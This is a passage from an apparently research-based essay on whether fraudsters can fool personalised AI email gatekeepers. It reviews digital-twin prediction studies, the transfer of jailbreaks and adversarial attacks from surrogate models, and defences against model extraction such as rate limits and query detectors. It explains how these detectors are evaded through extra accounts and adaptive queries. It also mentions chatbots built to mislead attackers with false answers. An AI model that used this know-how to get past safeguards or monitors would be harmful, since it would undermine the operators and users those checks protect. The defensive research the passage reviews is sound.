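An attacker with some of a person's data still has to turn it into good predictions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the most favourable evidence that this is possible. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to predict each person's answers. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview.

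| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same data, with an open model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

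People don't always give the same answer twice, so 79.5% is a more sensible ceiling for accuracy than 100%. With the interview and survey answers, Opus 5.5 closed about two-thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and reaching that ceiling. Demographic facts alone hardly helped.

The results were much worse when participants made decisions with money at stake. In five economic games, in which people chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger, the average error with interview and survey data was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants who repeated the games two weeks later came within 0.21 of their own earlier choices, so individuals were consistent in ways the models did not predict. The models also tended to predict more rational behaviour than people showed.

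The 2025 work on *digital twins*, models given one person's data to answer as that person would, is more discouraging. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. When participants repeated 17 tasks, their answers matched their earlier ones with an average accuracy of about 82%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then compared the responses of participants from the same group with those of their twins in 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes.

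| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| All of a person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that chose 6 on a seven-point scale when the person chose 5 scored 0.833. Even random answers can score fairly well on this measure. The correlation measures how well the twins predicted which people would score higher than others. Having hundreds of each person's answers improved the correlation only a little.

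Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new subjects, from luxury goods to sharing news, while Park and colleagues' model often had to predict attitudes similar to ones the person had already described. Opus 5.5 is also a much newer model. The gap between the studies probably has several causes, but it suggests that a twin that is accurate in one area may be less accurate in another.

The attacker may not have to interview anyone. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey started decades earlier for other purposes. On 183 questions the twins had not seen, the best accuracy was 78.8%, measured on the same kind of scale as Peng and colleagues', and the best correlation was 0.590. The unseen questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, which probably raised these scores. Companies hold similar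 records about their customers, so a leak could give an attacker usable material about people who have published nothing.

### From survey answers to one screening decision

None of these studies predicts whether a person, or a gatekeeper trained on that person, would let a particular email through. Survey respondents all answer the same questions and the studies report the average result, whereas an attacker chooses the question and needs only one useful answer.

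A twin's average accuracy, like a surrogate's fidelity, is therefore a poor guide to its value to him, and even a mediocre twin can help a lot. Suppose that 20% of the invoices that pass the shared model would also pass the bookkeeper's personal version, and that a twin predicts the personal version's verdict correctly 75% of the time, whichever verdict it is. Among the invoices the twin passes, the share that would get through is

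(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25) ≈ 43%.

The attacker's odds have more than doubled, even though the twin is wrong a quarter of the time. Nobody has measured how accurately a twin predicts screening decisions, and results from economic games suggest that its accuracy could be much lower than survey results imply.

The closest evidence on everyday behaviour comes from phones. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used a month of screenshots from 20 people, about 1,800 hours of use. They trained a separate model for each person on two weeks of data, used the third week to check the training, and tested it on the fourth. Each model had to predict the person's next eight actions from their last 16. Another AI rated each prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did.

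The personal models scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for the best general model tested, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples of the person's past behaviour. About 17.1% of the personal models' predictions scored at least 0.5, meaning that they were broadly right. This rose to about 26% when the models were most confident. These are good results for a task with thousands of possible outcomes. A gatekeeper's verdict has only three, so predictions of it could be much more accurate.

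Shaikh and colleagues also trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others. The advantage over the best general model fell from 39% to 13%, even though the model could look up each new person's own history. They suspect that training on the individual is especially effective. If that is also true of screening, a gatekeeper trained on the bookkeeper's private logs would have a real advantage over a surrogate trained only on her public writing.

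The attacker, however, has to predict the gatekeeper, which may be a poor imitation of the bookkeeper. In Park and colleagues' tests, simulations given only demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time, but with a simulation given no personal information 75% of the time. A weakly personalised gatekeeper could similarly make most of its decisions as the standard product would, so the fraudster could predict it quite well without knowing anything about the bookkeeper. Simulations based on rich interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%), but they still had a lot in common with the generic one.

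### Can both of Branwen's claims be true?

Branwen thinks that individual differences are simple and that the main ones, such as personality and moral values, may take only kilobits to describe. Yet he finds that chatbots imitate him badly, despite having access to millions of his words, and he thinks GPT-3 understood him better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro does in 2026.

His explanation is that the information is there but chatbots can't use it, because *post-training*, the stage that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, gives them a fixed personality that makes it harder to imitate anyone else. He also thinks a few well-chosen questions can be more useful than years of ordinary writing.

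In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychological experiments. Post-training made models worse at predicting human responses in every family they tested, and the decline grew from one generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to the next. But one model trained on people's choices in experiments predicted responses better than the model it was built from, so further training can also help.

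Binz and colleagues also gave the models facts about each participant, including age, education and, where available, questionnaire results. These made almost no difference to the predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The same was true of models that had not been through post-training, so the assistant personality it produces can't be the whole explanation. The facts may have been too few or too general, since most of the experiments tested things like reactions to words and simple choices, which a person's nationality does little to predict.

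Results for writing style are similar. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six chatbots five samples from each of 400 ordinary writers and asked for new texts in the same style. The chatbots came fairly close for news articles and emails but did badly with blogs and forum posts, and extra samples helped little. This agrees with Branwen's experience, but he proposes training a model on each writer, which Wang and colleagues deliberately did not do. Training raised the survey score of Park and colleagues' open model from 69.0% to 75.2%, but that model learned from other participants' answers to the same questions, so this doesn't show what training on one person alone can do.

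The claim that people are simple to describe also has some support. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Kinzinger and Hartmann found that the last quarter of a person's data added little. Either result could mean that a small amount of information captures most of what is individual about someone, or that current models can't use the rest.

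Which explanation is right matters a great deal for security. Branwen's few kilobits, equivalent to a few hundred characters of text, are far more than the 128 or 256 bits in an ordinary encryption key, but unlike a key, they are not random. If a short questionnaire can recover them, as he suggests, a stranger with enough of someone's public writing may be able to recover many of them too. A model good enough to serve as that person's gatekeeper would probably also be good enough to serve as the attacker's surrogate.

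If models remain poor at imitating people, the attacker's surrogate will predict her badly. But her gatekeeper will also predict her wishes badly, and Branwen's argument that it resists manipulation depends on its predicting them well. Poor imitation therefore protects her only if her gatekeeper is much better at it than the attacker's surrogate, which requires private data that substantially affects its verdicts.

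The bookkeeper's outstanding orders could make that difference. However well a stranger understands her personality, they can't infer from it which suppliers owe her an invoice this week, and a stolen list of orders is soon out of date. But the suppliers know, and so does anyone reading their email.

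## Whether attacks tuned on a copy work on the original

A fake invoice that gets past the fraudster's surrogate will also get past the bookkeeper's gatekeeper only if the two models make the same mistake. In published experiments, the share of attacks tuned on one model that also worked on another ranges from under 1% to over 85%. The share depends on how similar the models are, the kind of attack and what the researchers count as a success.

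### Why two models make the same mistakes

The simplest explanation for why attacks transfer is that models trained on similar data rely on the same features. Real invoices often arrive as replies in a long email thread, so two filters trained on ordinary business mail may both treat a thread as a sign that an email is legitimate. A fake thread then fools both, even if one is a simple word-counter and the other a large language model. If this explanation is right, attacks should stop transferring when the training data differ, for example when one filter was trained on many fake threads and the other on none.

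Another explanation looks at which changes to a message move each model's score the most. Mathematically, these sensitivities form the model's *gradient*. Suppose two filters score an invoice on how urgent it sounds and how strange its link looks:

gatekeeper's score = 3 × urgency + 1 × strangeness

surrogate's score = 1 × urgency + 3 × strangeness

For a change of a given overall size, the best way to lower the surrogate's score is mostly to make the link look more normal. A change of size 1 in the best direction lowers the surrogate's score by 3.16 points but the gatekeeper's by only 1.90. The ratio between these numbers is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

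cos θ = (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6

If the invoice has to lose 2.5 points to pass either filter, this version passes the surrogate but not the gatekeeper. A change about a third larger would have got it past both. Attacks should therefore fail to transfer when the gradients point in different directions, most often with drafts that only just pass the surrogate.

Early support for this idea came from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found a single, almost invisible alteration that made a network misclassify most of the pictures they added it to. It also worked very well on other networks. They concluded that the boundaries between categories in these networks have related shapes.

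The third explanation is that attacks transfer because the two models represent inputs in similar ways. Before a language model produces an answer, it converts its input into long lists of numbers, called *representations*, and it gives similar representations to inputs it treats as similar. If two models arrange inputs in much the same way and one places a fake invoice among the real ones, the other probably will too. Transfer should then depend on how similar the arrangements are, and researchers could measure that similarity without using any harmful inputs.

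*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that interfere directly with its representations. The researchers built representation attacks that worked as well as input attacks on the image classifier they targeted but failed on others. Similar attacks on language models also failed to transfer. A stranger who emails the bookkeeper can only change its input, and attacks of that kind transfer more easily.

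Image jailbreaks are a partial exception, since they have often failed to transfer. According to a later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, language models receive text through a shared set of word pieces, but each model converts images into numbers in its own way. An altered image therefore behaves more like an attack on one model's representations, which would explain the failures.

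Models that learn from similar data also tend to have similar gradients and representations, so the three explanations overlap and most experiments can't distinguish between them.

### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a method that uses an open model's weights to search for a string of apparently meaningless text. Adding the string to a harmful request makes the model more likely to answer. They tuned their strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, then tried them on commercial models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strings succeeded over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1. It seemed that anyone with an open model could prepare attacks on systems whose weights they had never seen.

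The main challenge came in April 2024 from *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, which Meade, Patel and Reddy later published as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They tuned strings on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried them on 13 open models. They measured how much each string increased the share of 25 harmful requests that each model answered.

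Six of the 13 models had been through *preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of several possible responses. The average increase was close to zero on each of them. Tuning the strings on these six models didn't help. Strings tuned on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Attacks generated by two other methods transferred just as inconsistently.

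Meade and colleagues attributed the different conclusions to the wider range of models in their own study, and did not think the earlier results were wrong. When they followed Zou and colleagues' procedure, they got similar success rates on the models that both studies had tested. They also saw transfer to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4.

Some attacks also failed on other models because they barely worked on the model they were tuned on. Strings tuned on the larger Llama 2 model increased its own harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average.

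In one experiment, they trained an unrefined Llama 2 model on answers from the safety-trained version, and the copy refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the original. But after 100 steps of the search, the strings had raised the rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points on the copy and not at all on the original. The copy had learned when to refuse without becoming as hard to fool. A fraudster with such a surrogate would find plenty of invoices that passed it, but most might then fail at the gatekeeper.

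Other work from the period found much more transfer. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that an attack developed on GPT-4 succeeded almost every time on three Claude models when the attacker had 100 tries. In *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, attacks tuned on Llama 3 worked 90% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 86% on GPT-4o mini. All these commercial models are now several generations old, so the percentages are of historical interest. Still, the disagreement between studies shows that the transfer rate depends on the attack and the pair of models.

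### Predicting transfer from similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied whether it is possible to predict which attacks will carry over from one model to another. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, for 10,329 attacks, and collected ten responses to each attack from every model. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request.

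An attack's *strength* was its average score over the ten responses, and its *success* was the highest of the ten. An attack that produced one fully harmful answer and nine refusals therefore had a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1.

To measure how similar two models were, the researchers used 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded each model's representation of every instruction at a point four-fifths of the way through the model, and listed the 100 instructions whose representations were closest to it. The similarity between two models was the overlap between their lists:

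similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

If the models agreed on 44 of the 100 neighbours on average, the similarity would be 44 / 156, or about 0.28. Two models that arranged the instructions at random would score about 0.005. The measure needs no harmful requests, so the score can't just reflect similarities in how two models refuse. But it requires access to both models' internal numbers, which a stranger wouldn't have for the bookkeeper's gatekeeper.

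Angell and colleagues then tested how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They used AUC, as in the Enron phishing simulation. Here it is the chance that a random attack that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a random attack that failed on the target. Strength was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models, so high similarity was a reliable warning sign. Low similarity didn't guarantee safety, because results varied for less similar pairs and some of them still shared many weaknesses.

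The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers took as a sign that it strengthens with size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are closely related 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so the 15 pairs among the six are weak evidence for a trend.

The AUC also measures ranking, not the transfer rate. It could be 0.9 whether half of all attacks carry over or only 2% do. A ranking still helps a fraudster with a surrogate decide which of his successful drafts to send. The finding suggests choosing the one that beat the surrogate most convincingly, as the gradient example would predict.

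Transfer also depends on the request and the style of the attack. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three properties that correlate with the transfer of meaningless strings. One is how strongly the harmful request triggers a model's internal refusal signal without the string. In the later version of Angell and colleagues' paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than ones that put the request into code. Scam emails are written in ordinary language, so they would probably transfer better than the coded requests did.

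### Training a copy to resemble its target

A correlation doesn't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues increased the similarity and measured what happened. They trained three models on the answers of larger or unrelated ones:

| Model that gave the answers | Model that learned from them |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
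| Gemma 2, 27 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |

The training data contained the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. It also contained 5,120 refusals of harmful requests, which the copy itself had produced before training and which were included so that it would not forget how to refuse. The target never received a harmful request, so its owner would have seen only ordinary use.

In the Gemma and Qwen pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to going from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. When a model learned from a larger member of its own family, similarity barely changed, perhaps because the two were already very similar.

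Transfer increased in all three pairs, both for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for new attacks tuned on each copy. It increased whether the researchers counted only the strongest attacks or included weaker ones. An attacker can apparently make a copy more useful without asking the target anything suspicious.

This is compatible with the result from Meade and colleagues, whose copy of Llama 2 was much easier to fool than the original. After training, a copy can share more of the original's mistakes and still make many of its own. The studies also counted success differently. Angell and colleagues used the best of ten responses from the target, while Meade and colleagues used one response, generated by always choosing the most likely next word. An attack that works one time in ten is a complete success by the first standard and usually a failure by the second. The bookkeeper's gatekeeper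 normally judges an email once, so the single-response count is closer to her situation.

The training experiment covered only three pairs, one set of training choices and one method of tuning new attacks. It also copied how a chatbot answers general questions, whereas a gatekeeper that only passes, blocks or asks would give an attacker much less to learn from. Nobody has shown that harmless emails and their verdicts would have the same effect.

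Many gatekeepers start from a public model, so an attacker may not need to train a copy. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal representations of a public Llama 2 model to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would work on an unseen model developed from it.

### Attacks on an extracted safety classifier

*Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) isolated the refusal decisions of four open models, including Llama 2, in smaller classifiers. The researchers tuned attacks on these classifiers, then tried the attacks on the full models. For three of the four models, the best transfer rate was above 70%.

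Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 70% of the time when they were tuned on a copy, a classifier built from half of the model, compared with 22% when they were tuned on the whole model. A likely reason is that a search on the classifier only has to change one decision, whereas a search on the full model has to find an input that makes a particular answer more likely, word by word.

An attacker with a surrogate can therefore sometimes succeed more often than one who attacks the gatekeeper directly. If a developer tests a gatekeeper with a search that often gets stuck, the results will make it look safer than it is. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues needed the model's weights, though, so the 70% applies only to a gatekeeper whose weights the attacker already has.

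### Using transfer as a defence

If attacks on large models often work on small ones too, a defender can use a small model to detect them. Cai and colleagues tested this idea with about 30,000 jailbreak prompts tuned on three large models. They gave the prompts to six small models, the largest with about a billion parameters, and used another model to judge whether the responses were unsafe.

The attacks transferred unevenly. Many prompts that targeted a large model produced only an occasional unsafe response from a small one, but ordinary requests almost never produced any. A few unsafe responses out of 20 were therefore a useful sign that something was wrong with the prompt.

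Their defence works in three steps:

1. A small model writes 20 draft answers to the incoming prompt.
2. A safety model checks each draft together with the prompt.
3. If it marks more than 15% of the drafts as unsafe, which means at least four of the 20, the system refuses the prompt. Otherwise the large model answers it.

This arrangement reduced the miss rate by an average of 32.4% compared with a safety model that read only the prompt. The reduction was much larger for meaningless strings (57%) than for a method that writes fluent text (7.74%), which is closer to how a scam email looks. The system handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the safety model alone, and took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to catch an attack.

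An adaptive attacker could try to find a prompt that fools the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult because the two models divide text into different pieces. That may be true for meaningless strings, but it's a weaker argument for ordinary prose. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had also looked strong before anyone tuned attacks against them.

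The design is also hard to apply to fraud. A small chatbot that starts explaining how to commit a crime has clearly received a bad prompt. But if it writes a polite reply to a fake invoice, that reply looks the same as one to a real invoice.

The direction of transfer also matters. Cai and colleagues tested transfer from large models to small ones, but a fraudster's surrogate will usually be smaller than the gatekeeper. Small models are often easier to fool, so an attack that beats a large model has a reasonable chance against a small one. Transfer in the fraudster's direction is less certain, though Cai and colleagues mention earlier work in which attacks did transfer from small models to large ones.

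### From refusals to fraud screening

Apart from the work on image recognition, the experiments described so far concern harmful requests to chatbots. Two studies from 2026 tested models that screen incoming material, which is closer to what a gatekeeper does.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested attacks on language models that classify network traffic. The researchers tuned altered traffic on three much simpler surrogate models, including logistic regression, then tried it on eight combinations of language model and dataset. Attacks tuned on logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time on average, and those tuned on a more complicated surrogate based on decision trees succeeded 50.1% of the time. Success rates ranged from about 29% to 40% on one dataset and from 48% to 57% on another.

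A surrogate that adds up a few weights has almost nothing in common internally with a language model, so these results fit the idea of shared features best, although the researchers say the results don't prove a mechanism. They also suggest that a fraudster might not need an expensive surrogate if a gatekeeper relies on simple, predictable signs. It is still unclear whether such signs reveal fraud in emails as much as they reveal malicious traffic.

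Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, studied the opposite mistake, in which a screening model blocks something harmless. They made invisible changes to ordinary pictures so that models that screen images and text would reject them. Such an attack could make a business's gatekeeper block real invoices. The attack succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model it was tuned on, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on other screening models. An exact copy was therefore much more useful for tuning the attack than a different model that did the same job. This fits the prediction that attacks hidden in images transfer badly.

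The table compares the main results. "None" in the second column means the researchers tuned the attack entirely on another model. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some studies count all attempts and others count only attacks that first succeeded on the copy.

| Study | Access to the target | Copy or stand-in | Transfer result | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | None | Small open chatbots | Over 85% on GPT-3.5; over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1 | Refusing harmful requests |
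| Meade and colleagues | None | Small open chatbots | Near zero on six preference-trained models | Refusing harmful requests |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to 52,000 harmless instructions | Chatbot trained on those answers | Higher after training in all three pairs | Refusing harmful requests |
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues | Full weights | Classifier extracted from the target | Best rate above 70% for three of four models | Refusing harmful requests |
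| Cai and colleagues | None to the small models | Large chatbots, with small ones as targets | Uneven, but enough to detect many attacks | Detecting jailbreaks |
| *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* | None | Simple classifiers | About 50% on average | Classifying network traffic |
| Shi and colleagues | Full weights of one model | The same model, or a different one | 75.6–85.9% on the same model; 0.7–3.7% on others | Screening images and text |

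None of these studies tested scam messages or payment requests, and none gave the target one person's private records. No study published in 2026 appears to have measured how well attacks transfer to a personalised gatekeeper.

The nearest substitute is another part of Shi and colleagues' experiment, in which the attacker didn't know what text a user would submit with the altered picture. The target therefore had information that the attacker lacked, but the attack still succeeded 78% to 84% of the time. However, a user's question about a picture of a dog contains no evidence about whether the picture is safe, whereas the bookkeeper's list of outstanding orders contains very good evidence about whether an invoice is real.

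Her private information also makes the fraudster's task harder. Suppose that 70% of the invoices that pass his surrogate also pass the standard product, and that 20% of those pass her personalised version as well. At least 14% of the invoices that pass his surrogate would then reach her, 140 times the 0.1% chance for an untested invoice. If the personalised version checked every invoice against her orders and passed only 0.5% of those that passed the standard product, the figure could fall to 0.35%. Researchers have measured how often attacks that work on a surrogate also work on the original for chatbots and network traffic, but they have not measured how often those attacks also work on a version personalised with private information.

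## Limiting and detecting queries

A fraudster who wants to train a surrogate on the gatekeeper's answers, or to test drafts on the gatekeeper itself, has to submit messages and learn how the gatekeeper handled them. The company that runs the gatekeeper can make both steps harder. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) list monitoring queries, altering outputs and restricting access as ways for an online service to protect its model, and warn that protection can make the service worse for customers.

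The company can try to prevent a copy, make the copy less accurate, or prove afterwards that someone made one. Only the first two protect the bookkeeper from the fake invoice, though proof may help the company in court.

### What the sender finds out

| Reply to the sender | What a fraudster learns | What it costs honest senders |
|---|---|---|
| A score | Whether each change to a draft helped | Nothing |
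| An immediate decision | Whether the draft passed | Nothing, and a blocked supplier can phone at once |
| A decision the next day | The same, but with only one round of revision a day | A day's delay before they learn of a problem |
| Nothing | Only what the bookkeeper does, such as replying or paying | They may wait weeks for a payment without knowing that she never saw the invoice |

Removing the scores is the easiest choice, because a supplier has no use for them. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attacker may then need up to 100 times as many queries to copy a simple model.

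A company that checks only how often a surrogate agrees with its neural network may underestimate the benefit of hiding the network's probabilities. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) trained surrogates of two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. Some surrogates learned from the target's full list of probabilities and others from its decisions alone. The probabilities improved agreement with the target by at most three percentage points, but they helped more with attacks. With 50 example images per category, the share of altered digits that transferred from the surrogate and made the target give any wrong answer rose from 48% to 65%.

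Hiding decisions has greater drawbacks. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper's gatekeeper blocks about ten legitimate emails a month. Without a notice, those ten senders don't know that they should phone her, but notifying every blocked sender also tells fraudsters that their emails failed. Delaying the notice is a compromise that mainly affects fraudsters who revise each draft based on the last result, since a hundred rounds at one a day take more than three months. It does little against someone who sends a hundred different drafts on the same morning. The company could also notify only established correspondents and put strangers' blocked mail in a folder for the bookkeeper to check, which leaves honest new suppliers with most of the inconvenience.

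A gatekeeper could also mislead the attacker. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that an open refusal encourages attackers to try again or switch to a stronger method. They tested chatbots that guarded private facts, such as an employee's team, by trying to make the attacker leave with a false answer. When the attacker already knew part of the truth, GPT-5.4 succeeded 27% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 34%. A much smaller model they trained for the task did 8 percentage points better than Gemini. However, everyone who talked to these chatbots was an attacker. A gatekeeper that falsely told blocked senders their messages had been delivered would also deceive the ten honest ones.

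### Rate limits and extra accounts

A rate limit caps the number of messages an account can submit in a given time. The time a fraudster needs is then

days = drafts / (daily limit × accounts).

Suppose an attacker subscribes to the same product the bookkeeper uses, and the company lets each account screen 50 emails a day. The company can't set the limit much lower, because the bookkeeper herself receives about 33 a day. Testing 5,000 drafts would take 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts.

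Account checks, such as asking for a payment card or a company registration, make each extra account more expensive, but how much this helps depends on how many accounts an attack needs. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) tested six attacks on an image classifier that banned any account submitting suspiciously similar pictures. The attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time and needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average. If each account cost $20 to open, 21 would cost $420, a small expense for an attacker sending invoices for nearly $50,000.

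An attacker can also stay below a rate limit by spreading queries over months. The delay matters little if the surrogate stays accurate in the meantime, so rate limits work better for a gatekeeper that changes often.

### Looking for a series of tests

One fake invoice may look like any other email, but a long series of test messages can have a recognisable pattern. Juuti and colleagues built a detector, also called PRADA, on this idea. For each new query, it calculates the distance to the most similar of the earlier queries that received the same answer. With ordinary use, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. Many copying methods generate new queries by changing old ones by a fixed amount, so the distances pile up around a few values. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA calculates a standard statistic, W, which is close to 1 when they follow a bell curve, and applies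 the rule

raise an alarm if W < δ,

where δ is a threshold that the company chooses.

On the digit classifier, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and another after 5,560, with no false alarms. The full attacks used about 100,000 queries. Detection was harder with traffic signs because a car approaching a sign takes a series of nearly identical pictures. The threshold needed to catch one of the attacks also set off many false alarms on such series. Legitimate email has similar patterns, since a supplier's monthly invoices may differ only in the date and amount.

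Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could avoid PRADA by dividing the queries among enough accounts, because PRADA examines each account separately. Hiding the pattern within one account would take at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself uses, and they found it hard to produce suitable ones. But an attacker who uses ordinary pictures may have no pattern to hide. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence, shows that PRADA is poor at detecting this kind of copying.

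*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that looks for near-duplicate images. The detector reduces each image to a short set of codes, a kind of fingerprint, and compares this fingerprint with those of earlier images from all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. Most of the attacks in the original tests needed thousands of queries, and Blacklight usually detected them within the first two to six. When it rejected every query it detected, no attack succeeded.

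Feng and colleagues then tested Blacklight and three similar detectors against attackers who adapted to them. Each rejection reveals something about how similar queries must be for the detector to reject them. Attackers who used this information raised the success rate of at least one method from almost zero to 99% or more for every detector and dataset tested. For one attack on small photographs, Blacklight raised the average number of queries only from about 900 to about 1,500. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost between $1 and $18.

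One change that made the Blacklight detector stricter raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how often detectors of this general type can catch attacks, so better settings alone can't remove the trade-off with false alarms.

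The attackers in these experiments could submit up to 100,000 queries and got an immediate answer to each. A subscriber to the bookkeeper's product might be able to do something similar, but a stranger emailing her would not. Most of the tests also used images, and a small change is easier to measure in an image than in an email.

### Detectors for text

Detectors designed for images can fail badly on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested one such detector, PRADA, unmodified on questions for language models in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. It flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers.

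Their own detector judges 1,500 queries at a time. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the whole batch with past traffic that the company believes to be honest:

difference = average similarity within the batch + average similarity within past traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

The result is close to zero if the batch resembles ordinary traffic. The detector sets the threshold by comparing batches of honest traffic with each other, so the company doesn't need examples of attacks.

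| Share of the batch that came from an attacker | Batches detected |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% (false alarms) |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

These are averages over 14 combinations of attack and ordinary traffic. At this rate, a company handling a million queries a day would get about two false alarms a day. A rival method caught 70.5% of the batches with a 5% share, but its false alarm rate of 14.2% would mean about 95 a day.

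The detector works much better on large batches. In tests on five of the combinations, reducing the batch from 1,500 queries to 100 cut detection at a 10% share from 93.6% to 4.8%. The bookkeeper receives 1,000 emails a month, so her mail alone would take six weeks to fill a batch of 1,500. A company that runs gatekeepers for thousands of customers could use this detector, but it would be of very little use to a gatekeeper working alone on her phone.

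Liu, Guo and Dong also tested two attackers who chose more ordinary-looking queries. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% for one and 78% for the other. But at least in this one test, avoiding detection also lowered their surrogates' agreement with the target, from 78% to about 70%. The detector also has to start with clean data. When attackers' queries made up 5% of the traffic it treated as honest, its false alarm rate rose to 62.7%.

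In a benchmark published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the same detector under harder conditions, along with PRADA and a third detector called SEAT. Each batch contained only 50 queries. One copying method generated its own questions and follow-ups, while the other drew its questions from a pool made up mostly of real people's requests to chatbots.

| Detector | Generated questions caught | Natural-looking questions caught | False alarms |
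|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Guo and Dong's detector | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

The false alarm rates come from only four honest batches, so PRADA's 25% represents a single batch. The detection rates come from 20 batches per method and differ much more clearly. The poor result with natural-looking questions is probably due partly to the small batches, but also to the similarity between the copier's questions and everyone else's. Someone who trains a surrogate on ordinary business mail would pose a similar problem for a gatekeeper's provider, though thousands of versions of one fake invoice should be easier to notice.

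### Spoiling the copy

If a company can't identify the copier, it can change everyone's answers to try to make them less useful for training. The October benchmark tested three ways of doing this. ADS changes how the target model chooses its words, DOGe adjusts the model's last layer, and Trace Rewriting rewrites the finished answer. The table gives the change in each surrogate's accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in its fidelity score.

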